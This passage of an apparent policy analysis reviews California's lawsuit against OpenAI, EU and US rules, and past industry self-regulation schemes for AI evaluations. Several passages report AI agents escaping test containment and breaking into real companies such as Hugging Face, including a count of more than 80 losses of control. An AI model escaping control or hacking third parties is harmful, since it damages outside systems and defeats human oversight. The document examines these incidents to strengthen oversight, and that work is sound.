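The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe tests expose companies, public bodies and ordinary people online to harm that outweighs the tests' value to society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This claim does not depend on what OpenAI told anyone, so if it succeeds, a company could be liable for unsafe testing even if it had never made a promise about testing.

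NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. The figure is not a count of cyberattacks. It came out only because the state was investigating, and no evaluator had been able to publish it.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. In a statement to the Associated Press, reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it pointed to the independent reports it had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Fifteen states have also demanded more transparency from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins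 Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, or $400,000 for the two OpenAI entities the state names, which is a negligible amount for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each person misled by a false statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

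An injunction would probably matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Many controls that are now voluntary would then be binding on OpenAI, and a judge could punish a breach. The order would not bind other companies, but they would have good reason to pay attention to it.

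### Industry practice as evidence of reasonable care

Bonta's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" would fit a negligence case, although his suit is not one. In a negligence case, the person who was harmed must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Courts often look at what other companies in the same business do, so a voluntary standard can influence the outcome even if the defendant never adopted it. This may happen with the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October.

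OpenAI's argument that every major company has the same problem would help it only up to a point. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, a tugboat company lost barges in a storm after sending out tugs without working radios, which could have picked up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court held the company liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

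The accord could also serve as evidence. Its signatories wrote that these controls and audits were "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". A company that signed it and then went without an outside assessment would find it awkward to tell a jury that a reasonable developer didn't need one.

But a victim has to prove a loss to win a negligence suit. Anthropic described the damage from its models' break-ins as limited, and the GitHub maintainer who rejected malicious code from UK AISI's test lost little more than time. Losses that small would rarely justify the cost of a lawsuit. Nor can anyone win a negligence suit over a weak evaluation unless it leads to harm, and even then the victim has to show that a better evaluation would have prevented the harm.

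### What California's statutes require

California has gone further than other states in imposing legal duties on frontier companies. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties for violations (Governor of California, 2025).

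Under SB 53, a large developer must also follow the framework it has published, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives a company's own safety policy some legal force, though the company writes the policy and can change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Developers must disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks, but they are not required to involve any.

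On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws governing who may work as an outside auditor. Neither requires a company to have an audit, although CBS News headlined its report *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

AB 1405 applies to "covered" audits, which examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes its main rules. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may carry out these audits. They may not take an assignment if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not review their own earlier work. In each report, they must describe the audit's limits and state whether the company followed its internal safety standards. They must keep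 their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The state can strike an auditor off the register for a violation and refer the case to the attorney general.

These rules settle some questions the accord leaves open. If Faculty's work at Anthropic counted as a covered audit, Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would be hard to reconcile with the rule on business interests. But a test of a model's hacking ability is not an examination of legal compliance, so the law may not cover much of what Irregular, SecureBio and Apollo do.

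The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher status for auditors, that of independent verification organisation. The state will grant it to auditors that show expertise in AI risk, and they will have to report each year on their methods and any funding that bears on their independence. A California Assembly analysis called them "super-auditors" that could judge whether a company goes beyond minimum compliance.

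SB 813 also gives companies an incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from a model, the company's audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's lawyers find the phrase unclear but think courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit's value to a company should depend on how good it was, because if courts gave credit for any audit, companies would have a reason to buy the easiest one.

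On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to move faster. The agency in charge must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. He also asked for advice on whether frontier companies should have to host verification organisations in their laboratories, and whether to widen the definition of a reportable incident to cover events such as the Hugging Face attack. The second request suggests that the current definition does not clearly cover such events.

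The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would make outside testing compulsory. The state proposes to set baseline standards itself and to require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and it could order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

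CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license verification organisations and could revoke a licence if one lost its independence or expertise. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days. A surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors would help fund public computing. The surcharge would make audits more expensive, which is tolerable if they are compulsory but would discourage companies from commissioning them if they remain optional.

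The panel also suggested that state officials consider assigning evaluators to companies. This is the most important proposal for evaluators' independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies in order to keep working with them. An evaluator assigned by the state would have less to fear from giving a company an unfavourable report.

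None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January.

### The EU's rules and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act already requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. Companies must test these models as an attacker would and document the results. They may do the testing themselves, because the Act only recommends outside evaluators.

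The Code of Practice is stricter. A company can sign it to show that it complies with the Act, and signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models as well. They may skip this outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one they have already assessed, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and could not find one. Such a search could easily fail, because the field has only a few dozen small organisations. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

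The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

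The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts would not need the company's invitation, as every evaluator now working inside OpenAI or Anthropic does.

By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over the incidents because the Act exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

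The exemption covers research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. On a plain reading, this includes a hacking test of an unreleased model. The lawyers' argument is strongest for the main model in the Hugging Face attack, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, because OpenAI had already released it to a limited group of organisations. It is unclear whether that release put the model on the EU market.

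The Act gives the Commission two possible replies. The better one is that companies must assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its use. This duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. It applies to companies that already have models with systemic risk on the market, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but a court may still have to decide how much of their internal work it covers. The other reply is that the exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", and the agents attacked a real company. This reply is weaker because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned these break-ins.

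If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate the evaluations a company relies on when it sells a model in Europe, but not the conditions in which a test could do harm. Containment at Irregular or inside OpenAI would depend on voluntary standards and ordinary laws against computer intrusion.

### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

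Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the regulator stop a model it considered dangerous, but would set no binding federal safety standards for companies to meet beforehand. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so they could no longer make the release decision alone, as OpenAI did with Astra. This requirement would do less about incidents during testing, which happen before a company needs approval.

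The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators would report to a regulator, an arrangement close to the bank supervision that Anthropic gave as a model for its own embedded evaluators. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Depending on how Congress worded the liability, a business with the same name as a fictional target could then have a claim without proving carelessness. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

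### The case for staying voluntary

Trump has made the argument from competition. He postponed an earlier version of the June order because he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, and at the signing of the accord he said the race with China would have a single winner. A compulsory waiting period would slow all American companies equally but not Chinese ones. The strength of this argument depends on how long testing takes. Twenty working days for outside evaluators is a real delay when companies release new models every few months, but it is short compared with the months they spend on training.

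A voluntary scheme can also start sooner. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators seven weeks after signing the accord, while California will not require auditors to register until 2029. This counts in the accord's favour, though the summer's incidents and Altman's pledge probably also pushed OpenAI towards these agreements.

The most serious objection to mandatory testing is that the methods are not ready. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that results vary more when tests cover groups of agents rather than single models. "It's a mess," she said. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research doubts that results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test. A law that required particular tests could make companies measure the wrong thing, and a pass might reassure people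 more than it should.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws partly on these grounds. It argued that the state was building its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could further fragment the rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Newsom himself vetoed a broader bill in 2024 because it based strict standards on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

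Expertise is also scarce. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people who know enough to evaluate these systems will probably have had some contact with the companies during their careers. Strict independence rules could exclude many of them, and a general requirement to hire evaluators could create more work than those who remain can do well.

### The case for compulsion

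Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the law to require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, because companies can otherwise almost dictate the terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, and he expects the notice period to shrink.

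OpenAI also supports binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company's policy chief called for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do, including common rules for testing and independent assessment. He conceded that frontier companies "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. He wanted developers to be required to monitor for misaligned behaviour and to promptly notify organisations whose systems a model breaks into during development. He thought industry standards should complement mandatory safeguards, not replace them.

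OpenAI has commercial reasons to prefer such a law. One set of federal rules would be simpler for it than a different set in each state, and it would rather have Congress than California require technical assessments. A company that helps draft the rules can also influence how strict they are. In its June blueprint for federal legislation, OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism" that would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

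But OpenAI's position deserves to be taken seriously because it would burden OpenAI itself. The company wants the duties to fall on a handful of well-resourced laboratories, which means itself and its main competitors, and it endorsed both of California's auditing laws. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the state bills it now supported and attributed the change to the recent jump in models' abilities. His argument also explains why a company might want to be bound. A laboratory that gives evaluators four weeks while its competitors give them four days loses time on every release, and a rule for everyone removes that disadvantage.

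Testing methods are immature, which is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute but a much weaker reason to let companies set the terms of access. Congress or a state could set a minimum number of days of access, limit what a company may redact and require a report to the victims of a break-in without waiting for a better science of evaluation. The law could let a regulator update the technical methods as they improve.

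It is harder to settle by statute who chooses the evaluator. If companies must hire an evaluator but can pick their own, evaluators will compete for their business, and lenient ones may do well. Assigning evaluators, as California's panel suggested, would prevent this, but the state would need officials who can tell good evaluators from poor ones, and it would have to recruit them from the same small pool.

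## How earlier voluntary schemes fared

AI companies had made safety promises to the White House before the 2026 accord. Fifteen signed voluntary commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Companies later made other promises at a summit in Seoul. Researchers have compared both sets of promises with what the companies later published. Chemical makers, nuclear operators and polluting factories in India have longer records, and there is data on whether behaviour changed in two of those three cases.

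### The 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

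The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in the first calculation and full marks in the second. In both calculations, at least ten companies published nothing that earned a point.

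Companies also scored poorly on outside testing. Only eight showed that they had brought in outsiders to look for weaknesses by attacking their models, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that this testing had covered every risk the commitment listed. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies got full marks because they made no models that generate either.

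These scores measure disclosure, which is not quite the same as compliance. A company with excellent but secret security would get zero, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior, because a company earned the same point for something it would have done anyway.

The two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, partly because the commitments were vague. For the same reason, a company and its critics could easily disagree about whether it had kept its commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise wording. They also recommend a public report, perhaps six months after signing, on what each company has done, but the 2026 accord does not require one.

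### The Seoul safety frameworks

In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks setting out what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. The promise to publish is especially easy to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories, eight of which had published no framework about 18 months later.

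*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 existing frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

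The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that took aviation decades, and the criteria follow an earlier proposal whose lead author also worked on this study. The 54% figure is more damaging to the companies because it measures them only against commitments their competitors have already made.

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks nobody had yet identified, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", so outsiders have no definite commitment to check.

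Stelling and colleagues graded the text of the frameworks, not what companies did, so a company could score well while ignoring its own policy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses how an outsider could check whether a company follows its policy. A reviewer could grade each commitment directly, but many are hard to measure, and the grade would depend heavily on interpretation. Or the company could first turn its commitments into specific controls for the reviewer to test, as companies do for financial audits. That would make the review more reliable, but it would also give the company another chance to decide what its commitments mean.

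### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic had made one of the most specific promises of this kind before the Seoul summit. From September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy set required safeguards for each level of dangerous ability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

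Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

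Anthropic (2026) also said its thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. By the time a longer laboratory study finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the results were too uncertain to do so. It added that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve.

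Stelling and colleagues had objected to this kind of reasoning two months earlier. They found that several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. Each company could cite the others as its reason. A promise to pause is also most valuable when competitors are not pausing, so a company that drops the promise for that reason defeats most of its purpose.

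Anthropic's argument about competition may still be right. A pause by one careful company could do little for safety if the others kept going, and Anthropic still has commitments that apply when it is confident that other developers are doing the same. But it conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and it gave up the promise before the promise had required it to pause.

The policy had some effects while the commitment lasted. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required companies to publish such frameworks, so voluntary standards can shape the law even if the companies that wrote them later back away from them.

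Anthropic (2026) also lists smaller adjustments in its public record of changes to the policy. In 2024, the company found that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Each change may have been sensible, and Anthropic disclosed them, which many companies do not do, but it did not need agreement from anyone outside the company.

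Version 3.0 replaced the pause commitment with public goals, which Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and with risk reports every three to six months, some of which must go to outside reviewers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The difference between being free to pause and being committed to it mattered in practice by November, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Version 3.0's plans for that threshold include security projects, closer monitoring and outside review, but no pause.

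### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The US chemical industry faced a similar problem of shared reputation in the 1980s. The accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in polls, most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989, the industry's trade association created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The scheme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

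The codes listed areas for companies to work on but set no targets. For example, a company had to reduce its waste continuously but could decide by how much, and could meet the requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes.

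King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They used data on the toxic emissions that US factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 chemical facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit. They counted a facility as dirtier than its peers if it emitted more than that estimate. They then compared the progress of companies in Responsible Care with that of companies outside it.

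Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, which fits the idea that poor performers have the most to gain from a respectable label. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but the check was weak because few companies joined or left. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme had slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

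The chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The industry improved faster after 1990, but members of Responsible Care improved no faster than they had before the programme. This may be because Responsible Care drew public attention to companies outside it, or because members reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look worse than they were.

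The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry was adding third-party verification, at least to a new security programme. King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through outside pressure or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

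AI companies' safety frameworks resemble the early version of Responsible Care. A company sets its own targets, usually judges its own progress, and gains some credibility from signing up. An industry body may be able to do little about a member that falls short, because competition law often limits how far rivals can punish one another for breaking an agreement.

King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law required both to report their emissions every year. There are no public totals for how often AI companies lose control of models under test, apart from the count California obtained from OpenAI. A researcher therefore could not use the same method to show that the accord worked, even if it worked perfectly.

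### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

US nuclear operators have accepted much more intrusive checks from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Membership is voluntary, but *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

INPO monitors data from each plant and sends inspectors, many of them experienced plant operators, to examine how staff run it. Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that this process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." Inspectors who have run plants know where to look. INPO shares the good practices they find with other plants.

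Insurance makes it hard for an operator that dislikes INPO's findings to leave the organization. US law makes nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident at any one plant, so each has a financial interest in how safely the others operate. Insurers use INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney, who writes a newsletter about nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He is a harsh critic of the regulator, but Camacho's account of the insurers supports his general point.

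INPO can also threaten to report a plant to the regulator. King and Lenox cite two occasions when INPO passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which could then carry out its own inspection. In one case, the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO rarely has to involve the NRC, because a plant's managers know that it can. According to a description on the NRC's website, the industry deliberately gave INPO the authority to put pressure on individual members.

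The evidence that INPO works is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not. The United States has had no nuclear accident comparable to Three Mile Island since INPO was founded, but serious accidents are rare anyway, and the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. Camacho cites MIT research from 1998 that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. This suggests that operators also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since INPO says even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

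INPO is now having trouble recruiting new reactor companies. As of April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined its scheme for suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the others, said it was too early to commit fully before knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). Many of the startups are years from running a plant, so they do not yet need the benefits of membership.

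The NRC plans fewer inspections of its own, and Nieh has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That is risky if the culture depends on operators' fear of the regulator. The two organisations also work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

AI companies could copy some of this. An insurer could charge more to cover a company whose containment had failed an outside inspection, and a contract could allow an evaluator to take an unresolved finding to a regulator. But no US law makes OpenAI pay for damage caused by Anthropic's models, so neither has the same reason to care how the other runs its tests. A law that made AI companies share the cost of such damage would give them that reason.

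Peer inspection would be harder for AI companies to copy. Regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without learning much of commercial value. An OpenAI researcher inspecting Anthropic's training runs would likely learn much more that a competitor could use. Nuclear inspectors also know what a well-run reactor looks like, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe.

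### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Letting companies choose their own evaluators raises another problem, and the best evidence on it comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required highly polluting factories there to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and sends pollution readings to the state regulator. Although the audits were legally required rather than voluntary, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as an AI company does when it commissions a test.

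The scheme's rules were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, well below the likely cost of taking and analysing the samples, and some auditors had evidently not taken them.

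Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the scheme for a random half of 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
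- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to repeat readings at some of the factories still under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously just below the limit.

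| Outcome | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the drop did not come from attracting more honest people.

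Factories with reformed audits also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other factories. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system raise the estimate, and capping the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

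The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in more than 70% of cases where readings exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where they were less than 1.5 times the limit. Truthful reports exposed mainly the worst polluters to these penalties, so those were the factories that reduced their pollution.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that pay had its own effect. The researchers doubt that any single change would have been enough. Auditors could have kept the higher pay and gone on inventing numbers if there had been no repeat readings. Repeat readings without assignment would have left them wanting a reputation for leniency. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually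 have learned to collude with the people checking them.

There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did, and several have published findings that embarrassed the companies they tested. But Gujarat's auditors had to be qualified and could lose their certification, and they still gave the regulator the results the factories wanted. The experiment is therefore a warning against relying on these two safeguards, which are also central to California's new register of AI auditors.

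Central payment would be the easiest change to adapt for AI. Random assignment would be harder because it needs a pool of interchangeable evaluators. Gujarat had 34 audit firms even in the second year, all qualified to take the same measurements, but AI evaluators specialise, and SecureBio could not replace Irregular in a hacking test. A regulator could still assign evaluators randomly within each speciality, but in some it might have only two or three to choose from.

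Repeat checks and pay for accuracy depend on there being a right answer. Two engineers who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar results, but two competent AI evaluators may reach different conclusions because one built a better harness. Paying them to agree could discourage the more thorough one. Repeat checks would work better for facts such as whether a test machine could reach the internet, or whether a report left out runs that went wrong.

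The engineers in Gujarat could also turn up unannounced and take a sample. An AI evaluator cannot repeat a colleague's test of an unreleased model unless the company provides the model again, and the company would then know a check was coming. Gujarat's regulator could make a factory let inspectors in, and could cut off its electricity if the readings were bad enough. No US authority has yet used comparable powers over an AI company's tests.
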